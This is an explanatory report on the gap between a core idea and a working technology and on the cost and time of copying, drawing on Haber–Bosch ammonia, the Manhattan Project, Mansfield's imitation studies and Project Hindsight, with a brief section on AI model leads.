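# From Known Idea to Working Technology: How Much Work Remains, and How Fast Others Can Copy It

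## What is the difference between knowing an idea and having a working technology?

A technology usually begins with a principle that can be described in a few pages, such as a chemical reaction that runs under certain conditions or a method for training a neural network. Turning that principle into something that works reliably at a price people will pay can take years of engineering. Economists, historians of technology and scholars of weapons proliferation have tried to find out how much work this takes and how much of it a latecomer must repeat. Their findings matter for patent law and arms control, and for artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies lead and many others, in several countries, are trying to catch up.

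The core idea of a technology is the scientific principle or central method that makes it possible, which someone could state in a paper. Routine domain effort is the ordinary engineering, testing, tooling and adaptation, specific to a field, that turns the core idea into something reliable. Routine work can still be difficult, and some of it yields inventions of its own. The line between the two is blurry. Klein, in *From Invention to Commercialization*, draws it between getting an idea and overcoming the hurdles to its economic use, but cites the economist John Jewkes's warning that insisting on an exact line is as foolish as trying to settle whether twilight is night or day.

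Knowledge of how to do such work can be codified or tacit. Codified knowledge is recorded in papers, patents, drawings, manuals or code. Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has written down, and that perhaps nobody could. According to Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whose definitions *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes, a stranger can get codified knowledge from a document or computer file, but people acquire tacit knowledge mainly through practice and personal contact. A copier who has every document may therefore still lack some of the know-how.

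Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's ability to use outside knowledge depends largely on the related knowledge it already has. They defined absorptive capacity as the ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. One study they cite found that students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal. Similarly, they argued, a company that does its own research is better at using other people's research, and one that neglects a field early may find it hard to enter later.

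### Three intervals

Discussions of technological leads often conflate three periods. The time to first application is the time from the core idea to the first version that works in use. The replication lag is the time from that first version until someone else first makes an equivalent, whether by copying it or by working it out themselves. Diffusion is the period in which the technology spreads from its first makers and users to most of those who could use it.

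These can differ widely for the same technology, because different obstacles govern them. An inventor may have to wait for neighbouring technologies. Klein reprints figures from a Battelle study of nine innovations, in which the time from conception to first realisation averaged 18 years. The video tape recorder took six, since it needed only existing technology. The heart pacemaker took 32, partly because the necessary electronics and materials did not yet exist and partly because of opposition inside and outside the medical profession. (All nine succeeded in the end, so the average leaves out the ideas that went nowhere.)

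A copier often finds the neighbouring technologies already in place. The difficulty of copying then depends on how much of the first maker's routine work the copier can skip by reading, hiring, buying a licence or stealing. The copier's motivation also matters. How fast a technology spreads among users depends more than copying does on price, the supply of inputs and what users already have. A closely guarded process can therefore take a long time to copy but spread fast once a second maker is willing to sell it to anyone. A process that anyone could copy may spread slowly because the old way is cheap.

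### Ammonia, from the bench to the plant

The Haber–Bosch process for making ammonia went through all three intervals, and historians have documented it closely. Ammonia, a compound of nitrogen and hydrogen, is a starting material for fertiliser and explosives. Around 1900 the world's main source of nitrogen compounds was sodium nitrate from Chile, and many Europeans feared that the deposits would run out. Air is mostly nitrogen, but nitrogen molecules are so stable that they react with very little. In 1908 Fritz Haber, a physical chemist at Karlsruhe in Germany, decided to use high pressure to force the reaction N₂ + 3H₂ ⇄ 2NH₃. High pressure favours ammonia because the reaction turns four molecules of gas into two. Heat speeds up the reaction but shifts the balance back towards nitrogen and hydrogen. Haber therefore needed a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being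 used up, and it had to work at a moderate temperature.

*The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I* (Travis, 2015) describes how Haber's assistant Robert Le Rossignol then built a steel apparatus less than a metre high. It passed three parts of hydrogen to one of nitrogen over the rare metal osmium at about 175 atmospheres and 550 °C, drew off the ammonia as a liquid and recirculated the unreacted gas. Recirculation was essential because the yield was only around 5 per cent. On 1 July 1909 three men from the chemical company BASF came to watch, including its nitrogen specialist, Carl Bosch. Bosch went home after a bolt sprang on one of the seals, but the other two stayed and the next day saw the apparatus run for about five hours, making 2 cubic centimetres of liquid ammonia a minute. The core idea now worked, although even this small rig contained a fair amount of engineering, including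 Le Rossignol's new high-pressure valve.

At that rate the apparatus would have made about 2 kilograms a day, while BASF's first plant would make 20 tons a day. In *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) listed what the company had to find before it could build the plant: cheaper hydrogen and nitrogen, a catalyst that would last, and equipment that could withstand the conditions.

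Haber had shown that a catalyst could do the job, but osmium was no use to industry. The world's supply was a few kilograms, and the finely divided metal turned to vapour on contact with air. Finding a cheap catalyst was largely a matter of trying thousands. The BASF chemist Alwin Mittasch searched for a substitute with thirty identical test units (Bosch remembered 24), each holding a two-gram sample. After more than 6,500 tests on 2,500 mixtures, his group found that iron with small additions of other substances worked. Testing continued until 1922, by which time the count had reached some 20,000.

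The equipment gave more trouble. No chemical manufacturer had handled hot gas at such pressures. BASF housed its first production converters, the steel tubes in which the reaction takes place, in an isolated reinforced concrete chamber, and they burst after 80 hours. Nitrogen was suspected first, but Bosch, who had begun as a metallurgist, examined the metal and found that hydrogen had seeped into the steel and attacked the carbon that gives it strength, leaving it brittle. None of the metals that BASF first tried as a protective layer worked. Early in 1911 Bosch got round the problem by using two walls. A thin liner of soft steel kept the gas in, a strong outer jacket bore the pressure, and small holes in the jacket let out the hydrogen that leaked through the liner before it could do harm. Bosch recalled that the solution "appeared simple and was in fact so", yet the whole process more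 or less depended on it.

BASF's engineers also made hydrogen from steam and coke, then had to remove the carbon monoxide, which poisons the catalyst. Flavell-While writes in *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch* that compressors failed at least once a day and that the team had to design its own measuring instruments. Hydrogen was the largest cost, and the high-pressure synthesis itself was, according to Bosch, only a minor one.

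BASF began production at Oppau, near Ludwigshafen, on 9 September 1913, four years and two months after the demonstration. That was quick for a chemical invention. The twenty in one of Klein's tables took between 3 and 39 years to reach commercial success. Haber received a Nobel Prize for the synthesis, and Bosch shared another in 1931 for high-pressure methods. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Bosch called the move from the scientific basis to industrial scale "a tremendous step".

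### The attempts to copy it

The core idea was public by 1913. Haber and Le Rossignol had published on their work, BASF had filed patents, and one of its senior chemists had outlined the process to a congress in New York. Travis notes that the patents disclosed enough to protect BASF but "not enough to enable technical working of the method". The First World War gave other countries a strong reason to copy the process. A British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, and BASF's ammonia went into munitions. BASF built a second, far larger plant at Merseburg, with a capacity of 220,000 tons, which was 75 per cent operating at the end of the war, according to *Nitrogen Fixation*. Francisci and Travis (2024) report in *The Early Development of the Casale Process* that the Allies, despite great efforts, failed to replicate the process before the fighting stopped.

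In Britain, government researchers could not develop equipment that withstood the heat and pressure. By March 1918 they believed, with some hesitation, that a commercial plant was possible, but at the Armistice in November they had only a small amount of ammonia from a laboratory at University College London. The following spring the chemical firm Brunner, Mond sent five people to examine Oppau for about five weeks, but thieves sawed through the floor of a railway wagon and stole their notes and drawings. An American associate shared its research, but this was not enough to design a converter. In December 1920 the firm paid two Alsatian engineers, who claimed to have worked with the equipment at Oppau and Merseburg, for detailed drawings of the Merseburg plant. An experimental unit followed in 1921. In 1923, ten years after Oppau, Brunner, Mond started making ammonia at Billingham in north-east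 England, in a plant modelled closely on Merseburg.

In 1917 the United States government ordered an ammonia plant at Sheffield, Alabama, from the General Chemical Company, which had been investigating the synthesis since 1913. Faults in the converters and the catalyst kept the plant from ever becoming fully operational. The government turned instead to cyanamide, an older way of capturing nitrogen that used more power and that the American Cyanamid Company had worked with since 1910. The company broke ground on an enormous factory at nearby Muscle Shoals in February 1918 and finished it in just over eight months. The comparison is imperfect because ammonia synthesis was the harder technology, but it still illustrates absorptive capacity well, since the country, the customer and the urgency were the same and American Cyanamid already knew its process.

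After the war, a federal laboratory took up the problem. The Science History Institute's *Model of a synthetic ammonia plant* puts its staff at about 110. The laboratory needed just over five years to resolve most of the difficulties, even with catalyst samples that American officers had probably taken secretly from Oppau. Another reason for the slow American start, according to Travis (2021) in *First Steps*, was that few people there wanted synthetic ammonia. Coke ovens, Chilean nitrate and cyanamide already met the demand for fertiliser. When firms began to adopt the laboratory's three-ton-a-day unit in 1924, they sold the ammonia for refrigeration or used it to make other chemicals. Part of the American delay was therefore due to low demand rather than technical difficulty.

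France had the best official access. French forces occupied the Oppau district, and in November 1919 BASF signed a contract promising technical assistance in return for letting the works survive. BASF's managers told a French commission that it would not be able to build such a plant, or to make it work if it did. The resulting factory, at Toulouse, did not open until 1927, and it used Italian technology. The delay was partly because of competition at home. The French inventor Georges Claude had been developing a rival process at around 1,000 atmospheres since 1917, and a government commission spent time comparing the two.

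Luigi Casale developed the Italian technology. He had spent a year in Berlin under Walther Nernst, whose studies of gas reactions ran parallel to Haber's, and he began working on ammonia in 1917. By 1919 he had a process that worked at about 800 atmospheres, using a naval gun barrel as an experimental converter. In the autumn of 1921 a Casale converter at Terni, north of Rome, began making two tons a day. Francisci and Travis count his process as the first successful rival to BASF's, which puts the replication lag at eight years, about twice the time BASF had needed to get from Haber's laboratory process to the Oppau plant. Casale's own work, however, took only four years, about the same as BASF's. The lag would be longer than eight years if an equivalent plant had to come closer to Oppau's opening output, which was ten times Terni's.

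BASF refused to license its ammonia process after the war, but Casale licensed his widely and also supplied the converters and compressors, so much of the routine work was already done for buyers. A Japanese firm bought a licence at the end of 1921 and was producing by 1924. Fifteen factories used the Casale process by the end of 1924, and around two hundred eventually did. BASF still made 90 per cent of the world's synthetic ammonia in 1928. By 1931, according to Travis, its share was below half, and the industry could make more ammonia than it could sell.

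### The same question in AI

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data. Its weights are the numbers that hold what it has learned, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls the "fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour". A training run is the computation that produces the weights. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

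Leads in AI have so far been much shorter than BASF's. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. How long future leads can last depends on whether most of the work is finding the core idea or routine effort. If it is finding the idea, the leader depends on secrecy, and others will copy the technology quickly once the secret is out. If it is routine effort, a leaked idea is worth much less, and the length of the lead depends on how much of that effort a copier can skip. Brunner, Mond skipped some of it by buying drawings, but still needed more than two years to make ammonia. Someone who downloads a set of weights skips the whole training run and has a working model the same day, but does not learn from the download how to make the next one.

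## How much of the work of an innovation comes after the core idea?

BASF worked for four years and ran thousands of catalyst tests on a reaction that already worked in Haber's laboratory. Economists have added up what firms spend at each stage of a project, and government researchers have traced finished products back to the research behind them, to find out how typical that is. In nearly every count, most of the money goes to work done after the core idea. The tracing studies disagree, mainly because they covered different periods and counted different things.

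### What firms spend before the first sale

The most detailed stage-by-stage figures come from the economist Edwin Mansfield's *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (1988), which paired 50 American firms with 50 Japanese firms of roughly the same size in the same industries, from chemicals and rubber to machinery and instruments. Each firm broke down the cost of developing and introducing a new product it had launched in 1985.

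| Stage | Japan (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Applied research | 14 | 18 |
| Product specifications | 7 | 8 |
| Prototype or pilot plant | 16 | 17 |
| Tooling, equipment and factory space | 44 | 23 |
| Manufacturing start-up | 10 | 17 |
| Marketing start-up | 8 | 17 |

The Japanese column adds up to 99 because of rounding. Applied research is research with a practical aim. The two start-up stages, both before the first sale, cover getting the production line to run properly and preparing the market.

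More than four-fifths of the cost in each country came after applied research. Some of that was marketing, which has little to do with making a technology work. Excluding marketing, applied research was about 22 per cent of the American total and 15 per cent of the Japanese total, so the later technical stages still accounted for most of the cost.

The stages only roughly separate the core idea from routine effort. Applied research includes plenty of routine testing, and engineers sometimes have their best ideas late. Mansfield's count would have put Bosch's double-walled converter under pilot plant or tooling, even though BASF had no process without it. The count also starts with applied research and stops at the first sale, so it leaves out the basic science behind a product and every improvement made after launch.

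The technology alone does not fix these shares, and firms that start from similar ideas can evidently divide the remaining work quite differently. In practically every industry in the sample, Japanese firms put almost twice as large a share into tooling and equipment as American firms did. Among makers of industrial robots, the shares were 23 per cent in Japan and 4 per cent in the United States. Mansfield attributed the difference to the Japanese emphasis on process engineering and efficient manufacturing.

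A second sample in the same article comes closer to separating the cost of the idea from the cost of the work that follows. Thirty matched pairs of firms reported the time and money they had spent on new products introduced between 1975 and 1985, with separate figures for products based on their own technology and those based on technology developed elsewhere. American firms saved very little by using outside technology, which suggests that the idea was not the expensive part for them. They spent less on development, but bringing the product to market took longer than with their own technology and cost about as much. Japanese firms took about 25 per cent less time and spent about 50 per cent less money when the technology came from outside.

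Mansfield's explanation was that the Japanese firms more often adapted the product technically or cut its production cost, while the Americans spent heavily on marketing it. The saving therefore depended on what the firm did with the technology as well as on the technology itself. (For copied products in general, Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, put the average imitation cost ratio at about 0.65.)

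National statistics show a similar pattern in less detail. For 2022, the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics classed about 15 per cent of the country's research and development (R&D) spending as basic research, 18 per cent as applied research and 67 per cent as development. The American firms Mansfield studied had reported 8 per cent for basic research and 23 per cent for applied research in 1985, which leaves 69 per cent for development.

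These splits record one year's spending on thousands of unrelated projects, so they don't show how the cost of a single innovation divides over its life. The basic research the country paid for in 2022 may lead to products decades later, or to none, while that year's development spending went to ideas of all ages. R&D budgets also leave out most of the cost of factories and marketing. In Mansfield's American sample, tooling and the two start-up stages made up 57 per cent of the cost of a new product.

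### The Manhattan Project

In the American project to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, a far larger share of the work came after the core idea. By 1940 physicists had worked out that idea, which was that a fast chain reaction in a few kilograms of the right material would release enormous energy. But the material was hard to get. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest. Plutonium has to be made in nuclear reactors and then separated from intensely radioactive fuel.

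*The New World* (1962), the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the uranium plants stood, cost $1.19 billion, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, cost $390 million, together 84 per cent of the total. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed and built the bombs, cost $74 million, or 4 per cent. Research and development listed separately cost slightly less than Los Alamos.

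Some of the money at Oak Ridge was spent because nobody knew in 1942 which way of separating uranium would work on a large scale. The army built plants for three methods, and built Hanford as well in case plutonium proved quicker. Someone who already knew which method worked could have left out some of those plants. The 84 per cent therefore includes both the cost of making the material and the cost of finding out how to make it.

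The work at Los Alamos shows that the cost of a step can be a poor measure of its importance. In 1944 the laboratory's scientists found that plutonium from reactors contained too much of an isotope that splits spontaneously. The simple bomb they had planned, which fired one piece of plutonium into another, would have blown itself apart before most of the plutonium reacted. They reorganised the laboratory around a much harder design, which used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides, and tested it in July 1945. If they had failed, the $390 million spent on making plutonium at Hanford would have produced no usable bomb.

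### How much depends on new science?

Surveys can ask whether a product could have existed without a particular piece of research. *Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1991) surveyed senior R&D executives at 76 large American firms in seven manufacturing industries. The executives estimated what share of the products and processes their firms introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have been delayed by at least a year, or never appeared, without university research done within 15 years of their launch.

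The averages were 11 per cent of products and 9 per cent of processes, but the figures were 27 and 29 per cent for drugs and 1 per cent for both in oil. Another 8 per cent of products and 6 per cent of processes had received very substantial help from academic research but could have been developed without it, usually at much greater expense. For innovations in the first group, an average of about seven years passed between the last academic finding they needed and the first commercial introduction. Haber's ammonia would easily have qualified for that group, since BASF opened its plant four years after a professor's demonstration.

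The other 89 per cent of products may also have needed more than routine work, because the survey asked only about universities and firms have ideas of their own. The 15-year limit excluded older science, as Mansfield acknowledged, and would have shortened the average lag. Executives also had to judge what would have happened without the university research, and they could not check their answers.

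Even where academic research was indispensable, it often stopped well short of an invention. Mansfield gives the example of two professors whose study of organic silicon compounds laid the groundwork for industrial silicones but did not provide the product. An earlier study by Gellman, which Mansfield cites, used a narrower test, counting only innovations where the invention itself was conceived at a university. These made up about 7 per cent of the 121 innovations studied, and 14 per cent of those classed as radical breakthroughs.

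### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Two American studies in the 1960s tried to answer this question by tracing particular technologies backwards. They came to opposite conclusions about basic science, meaning research done to extend knowledge with no application in mind.

The Department of Defense ran the first of these studies to find out what its research spending had produced. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft, sea mines and a night-vision scope. Teams of scientists and engineers looked for what was new in each system compared with its predecessor. They then interviewed the people responsible and traced each idea back through its sources to its originator.

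The teams counted "events", each of which began with a novel idea and ended when someone had tested whether it was feasible. They documented 710 events, of which the report classes 91 per cent as research in technology and 9 per cent as science. The report found very little evidence that recent basic research had contributed directly to better weapons. By budget category, 9 per cent of the events arose in research, 28 per cent in exploratory development, and the rest in later stages.

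Many of the events came surprisingly late. About 41 per cent of those for the Lance missile and about 60 per cent of those for Minuteman II occurred after engineering development had begun. Lance was one of at least three projects that went ahead after assurances that the necessary knowledge was already available, but the record of events showed that it was not. According to the report, design engineers judge a proposed system by extending their own experience, and the more advanced the system, the further they have to extend it. Work that looks routine at the start can turn out to need a good deal of invention.

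In *Project Hindsight*, an earlier account published in *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson attributed the gains in performance and cost largely to the combined effect of many innovations, rather than to one or two big ideas. Only 10 per cent of these innovations existed when the previous system was designed.

The National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds basic science, commissioned the other study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) follows five innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen solid to study them. About 70 per cent of the events it traced were "non-mission" research, which scientists did without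 the eventual application in mind.

Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study went. Hindsight counted only work done after the Second World War. The Polaris missile entered service in 1960, so Hindsight could trace its history back 15 years at most. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s, and found that non-mission research was most frequent between 20 and 30 years before the innovation. With Hindsight's cut-off, TRACES would have missed most of the non-mission research behind its five innovations.

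Comparing each weapon with its predecessor had a similar effect, because it excluded from the count any science that both generations used, however much they depended on it. The Hindsight report acknowledges that a tally of every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law in the 20 systems would far exceed the number of recent events, and it calls the contribution of basic science over 50 years or more immense.

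The definitions also differed, because Hindsight sorted events largely by what people had done and TRACES sorted them by purpose. In Hindsight, developing a new material counted as technology, and so did showing that an untried principle could perform some elementary function. A physicist who made a new magnetic material out of curiosity could therefore have contributed a technology event to Hindsight and a non-mission research event to TRACES. Even within Hindsight, "research" was used inconsistently. *A review of the research origins of the LANCE weapon system*, Brown's supplement to the project, labels 46 of 57 events as research, although 24 of those concerned solid-state components and would probably have counted as technology in the main report.

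Both studies also gave every event the same weight, so the transistor, one of the few basic-science contributions in Hindsight, counted for no more than an improvement to a part in a single missile. The Hindsight report considers equal weighting reasonable within one weapon system, where perhaps 100 to 200 advances each contributed a little, but not for advances that many systems share. The choice of cases also biased the results in different directions. Successive models of a weapon are likely to show a lot of engineering, whereas the electron microscope and the pill were new kinds of thing. And each sponsor had an interest in the answer it got.

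The two results are compatible given their dates, because in both, science tends to come early and technology late. Hindsight's short window is arguably more useful to someone trying to copy a technology, since they can learn 30-year-old science from textbooks. TRACES is a better guide to what a society must fund if it wants new kinds of technology.

Neither study measured routine effort. Hindsight instructed its teams to leave out normal engineering within the existing state of the art, and an event qualified only if the people involved could not be reasonably certain of success. The 91 per cent is therefore a share of the inventive steps and excludes all the drawing, testing and assembly that any competent team could have done.

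### Improvement after launch

Mansfield's cost figures stop at the first sale, but a technology's first version is often poor. In *A Measure of the Rate of Technological Progress in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (1958), John Enos compared the savings made when a new refining process replaced an old one with those made by improving the new process afterwards. Across the major new processes he studied, including several for cracking heavy oil into petrol, replacement cut costs by about 1.5 per cent a year on average and later improvement by about 4.5 per cent.

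In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), Samuel Hollander used the chemical company DuPont's records to explain why the cost of making rayon, an artificial fibre, had fallen so far at its plants. He classed a technical change as minor if people skilled in the field would have thought it fairly easy beforehand, which is close to what this report means by routine domain effort. At most of the plants, minor changes together saved more than major ones.

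A copier who reproduces the original version may therefore still be well behind, because the first maker has kept improving it. But those improvements depend on larger inventions. Hollander thought that the minor changes would eventually have run out without an occasional major one, and the later savings in Enos's study could not have happened until someone had introduced the process. It therefore makes little sense to divide the savings between the original invention and its improvements. Both studies also cover factories that made much the same product for decades, which gave small savings time to accumulate. A product that is obsolete after two years leaves far less time for them.

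### Is the expensive part the difficult part?

The cost studies make it fairly safe to say that most of the money goes on work after the core idea, but they do not establish that this work is what holds a copier back. Much of the later spending buys steel, buildings and machine tools, which anyone with enough money can order. Tooling and equipment took 44 per cent of the cost in Mansfield's Japanese sample, and some of it must have come straight from suppliers' catalogues. The obstacle may instead be something that hardly appears in the accounts, such as lacking the few people who know why a converter keeps bursting.

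BASF's accounts would have shown the same mismatch between cost and difficulty. Each of the thousands of catalyst tests was simple, and a rival could have hired chemists to repeat them. The converter's double wall was cheap by comparison, but it depended on one metallurgist's insight. Cost matters most when a copier is short of money or time. A rich government in a hurry is more likely to be limited by a shortage of skill.

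A separate problem is that some studies sampled only successes. Hindsight examined only equipment that had been developed successfully, and TRACES only innovations important enough to be worth tracing, so both leave out ideas that never worked and the money spent on them. In *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, Mansfield describes an earlier study as "not confined to 'winners'". It picked innovations at random from those that the participating firms had recently carried out, and a very substantial number had made low or negative returns for their firms. Even this sample, however, included only ideas that had got far enough to count as innovations.

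Leaving out failed projects can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a product costs 100 to bring to market, including 18 for applied research, as in Mansfield's American sample. If the firm also spent 18 each on researching four other ideas, and dropped them all after that stage, it spent 90 on research and 82 on everything else. Research then accounts for 52 per cent of the total instead of 18. If the four had failed later, at the pilot plant, development's share would have been larger. Mansfield's breakdown covers only products that reached the market, so we cannot tell from it which case is closer to the truth.

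Researchers also still lack a settled way to attribute the returns from R&D or to establish what would have happened without a given investment. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy organisation, lists both among the foundational questions of its research agenda. Hindsight's teams faced both problems in the 1960s. A version of the attribution problem also arises in AI companies' accounts, since the cost of a model's final training run leaves out the experiments that led up to it.

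Failures matter less to a firm that copies a product already on sale, because it does not have to pay for the four ideas that the first firm abandoned. In the example above, the first firm spent 172 to get one product. A copier that had to repeat all the later work, but none of the research, would spend 82. That is 82 per cent of the cost of the successful project alone, but less than half of the first firm's total spending.

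## How much cheaper and faster is it for a firm to copy than to invent?

*Imitation Costs and Patents*, a 1981 study of actual products by Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, found that copying cost on average about 65 per cent as much as the original and took about 70 per cent of the time. That cost is lower than the 82 per cent in the last section's example. Mansfield later described the paper as the first empirical study of the topic.

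### The 48 products

The three economists collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. They chose the firms more or less at random from the major ones in the north-eastern United States, and chose the products the same way from those the firms had recently introduced. Other firms had already copied 34 of the products, so the figures for the cost and time of copying these come from experience. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated the cost and time. The study covered only legal copying.

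Imitation cost included everything the copier spent to develop its version and bring it to market, including applied research, specifications, the pilot plant, factory equipment, and the start-up of manufacturing and marketing. If the original had a patent, the cost of inventing around it counted too. The imitation cost ratio is this total divided by what the innovator had spent. Imitation time ran from the start of the copier's applied research, if it did any, until its product went on sale. Unlike the replication lag, it leaves out any time the copier waited after the original launch and includes any work it did before that launch.

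The ratios varied widely around their averages. For about half of the products the cost ratio was either below 0.40 or above 0.90, and for about half the time ratio was either below 0.40 or above 1.00. Products that were expensive to copy also tended to be slow to copy. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, and not because the copies were better. In many of these cases the innovator was ahead in the field, often because long experience with related products had given it know-how that patents do not disclose and that rivals could not easily get.

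Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, traced much of the variation to the share of the innovator's costs that went to research, whether the product was a drug subject to federal regulation, and whether it was a new use for a material that another firm had patented. The effect of research share makes sense if copiers save most where the innovator spent most on finding things out. Regulation is a different kind of obstacle, since a copied drug may need its own tests however well the copier understands it.

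### What the 65 per cent includes

These results suggest that someone given the core idea still has to pay about two-thirds of the original cost. That is a reasonable first guess, but the figure combines several things.

The copiers in the study usually had much more than the idea. They could buy the finished product and take it apart, read any patents and try to hire people who had worked on it. Someone with only the idea would presumably save less than 35 per cent.

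Much of a copier's money went on things that have little to do with knowledge. In Mansfield's later American sample, tooling, equipment and factory space took 23 per cent of the cost of a new product, and marketing start-up took 17 per cent. Suppose an innovator spends 100 in these proportions and a copier spends 65, including the full 40 for those two items. The copier then spends 25 on all the remaining work, compared with the innovator's 60, so it avoids more than half of the technical cost. This is only a rough illustration, because the cost shares and the 65 per cent imitation ratio come from different samples and a copier might also save on tooling.

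The 34 copies exclude failed attempts, because a firm that tried to copy a product and gave up never put anything on sale. The innovator's cost also seems to exclude ideas it abandoned. If the four failed projects from the earlier example were added to that cost, a copier that paid 65 would have spent only 38 per cent as much as the innovator.

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports a larger survey, answered by 650 R&D executives in 130 American manufacturing industries. The executives estimated how much a firm would have to spend on R&D alone to duplicate a competitor's innovation, and how long it would take to have a significant impact on the market. The table gives the range that contained the largest number of industries' median answers.

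| New product | Cost of duplicating, as % of innovator's R&D | Time to duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 76–100 | 1–3 years |
| Major, unpatented | 51–75 | 1–3 years |
| Typical, patented | 51–75 | 1–3 years |
| Typical, unpatented | 26–50 | 6–12 months |

Answers for new manufacturing processes were similar, though processes tended to be slightly slower and more expensive to duplicate than products. For a major patented product, respondents in a third of the industries expected duplication to cost more than the original R&D or thought it impossible to do in time. Some products that patents protected poorly were also very expensive to duplicate, including guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery. Levin and colleagues attribute this to the products' complexity, which makes them expensive to reverse-engineer.

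These are opinions about typical cases, whereas Mansfield's figures mostly describe particular projects. Executives within an industry disagreed so much about cost that the differences between industries were not statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. They agreed more about time. Even so, both studies indicate that a copier can usually avoid a good part of the technical work, but still has to do more than half of it for a major innovation.

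### Patents slow copiers less than one might expect

Rivals had copied about 60 per cent of the successful patented innovations in Mansfield's sample within four years of launch. The firms estimated that patents had raised the cost of copying by a median of 11 per cent. The median was about 7 per cent in electronics and machinery and about 30 per cent for drugs, because without a patent a rival could often find out cheaply what was in a new drug and start making it.

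A few patents made copying much more expensive or much slower. Mansfield's 1984 article gives estimates for 33 products. A patent raised the cost of copying by less than 20 per cent for 23 of them, but at least doubled it for six. Firms thought patents had delayed the first copier by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 per cent.

Executives in the 1987 survey said the main weakness of patents was that competitors could legally invent around them. A patent can also help a copier learn how something works. For two of the unpatented products in Mansfield's sample, a patent would have made copying cheaper and quicker, because the innovator would have had to disclose information it had kept secret.

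A low imitation cost ratio made a product more likely to have an imitator within four years. Industries whose products were cheap to copy also tended to be less dominated by a few large firms.

### When does the copier start?

The replication lag depends on how long copying takes and on when the copier starts, and so on how soon it learns what the innovator is doing. Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), based on data from 100 American firms, found that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months and had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year.

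Suppose an innovation took five years and $100 million from the start of applied research to launch. A rival waits until a year after launch, when it knows how the product works, and then starts copying it. At Mansfield's average ratios for cost and time, the rival spends $65 million and 3.5 years, and reaches the market 4.5 years after the innovator.

Suppose another rival acts on the earlier leak, the news that the innovator had decided to go ahead with development. If the innovator made that decision one year into the project and the news took 18 months to get out, the rival starts 2.5 years before the innovator's launch. If it also needs $65 million and 3.5 years, it launches only a year after the innovator.

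The early rival probably won't get such a large discount, though, because halfway through the project there is no product to buy and take apart. The innovator may not have settled on a design, and nobody yet knows whether it will work. The rival therefore has to solve most of the problems itself and pay for its own failed attempts. If it gets no discount, it will spend the full $100 million and take the full five years.

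| Copier | Starts | Cost | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for the product | 1 year after launch | $65 million | 4.5 years after launch |
| Acts on the leak, average discount | 2.5 years before launch | $65 million | 1 year after launch |
| Acts on the leak, no discount | 2.5 years before launch | $100 million | 2.5 years after launch |

Even with no discount, the early copier finishes two years before the firm that waited, at an extra cost of $35 million. The firm that waited saves 1.5 years of work by copying a finished product, but it starts 3.5 years later. The early copier also takes more risk, since the project might fail for both firms.

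The same calculation works for other cases. If the innovation took T years, the copier's time ratio is r, and it starts s years after launch (with s negative for an earlier start), then:

replication lag = s + rT

If T is five years and s is one year, a ratio of 0.40 gives a lag of three years and a ratio of 1.00 gives a lag of six. About half of Mansfield's products had ratios outside that range, so a forecast for any single product is very uncertain.

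The example also suggests that many real copiers started before they could examine the finished product. The firm that waited took 4.5 years, whereas rivals copied most of the successful patented innovations in Mansfield's sample within four years. The other possible explanation is that the typical project took less than five years.

### Why being first can still pay

Innovators routinely launched products that others could copy for two-thirds of the cost or less. Some innovators had other protection, such as a well-known brand. More often, according to Mansfield, they expected to profit even if imitators appeared within a few years.

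Executives in the 1987 survey rated how well different methods protected the competitive advantage of a new product or process, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For products, sales and service efforts scored 5.6 and lead time 5.4, compared with 4.3 for patents and 3.6 for secrecy. For processes, lead time scored highest, at 5.1, and patents scored lower than secrecy. Drugs were the only heavily sampled industry in which most respondents rated product patents above every other method.

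A firm could have a long lead time in this sense even if its product was easy to copy. Most of the survey's measures of the cost and time of duplication had no significant correlation with how effective firms found lead time, and the rest had only a weak one. A firm that is first can cut its costs through experience and win customers while its rivals are still developing their versions. By the time rivals enter the market, the version they copied may also be outdated.

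Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, asked similar questions of managers at American industrial laboratories in 1994. They received 1,478 responses and analysed 1,165, leaving out very small firms and units. Managers estimated the share of their innovations that each method had protected effectively, rather than giving the method a score. For products, the averages were 53 per cent for lead time, 51 per cent for secrecy and 35 per cent for patents. For processes, secrecy had the highest average, at 51 per cent, and patents averaged 23 per cent. Firms could use several methods for the same innovation, so the shares can add up to more than 100 per cent.

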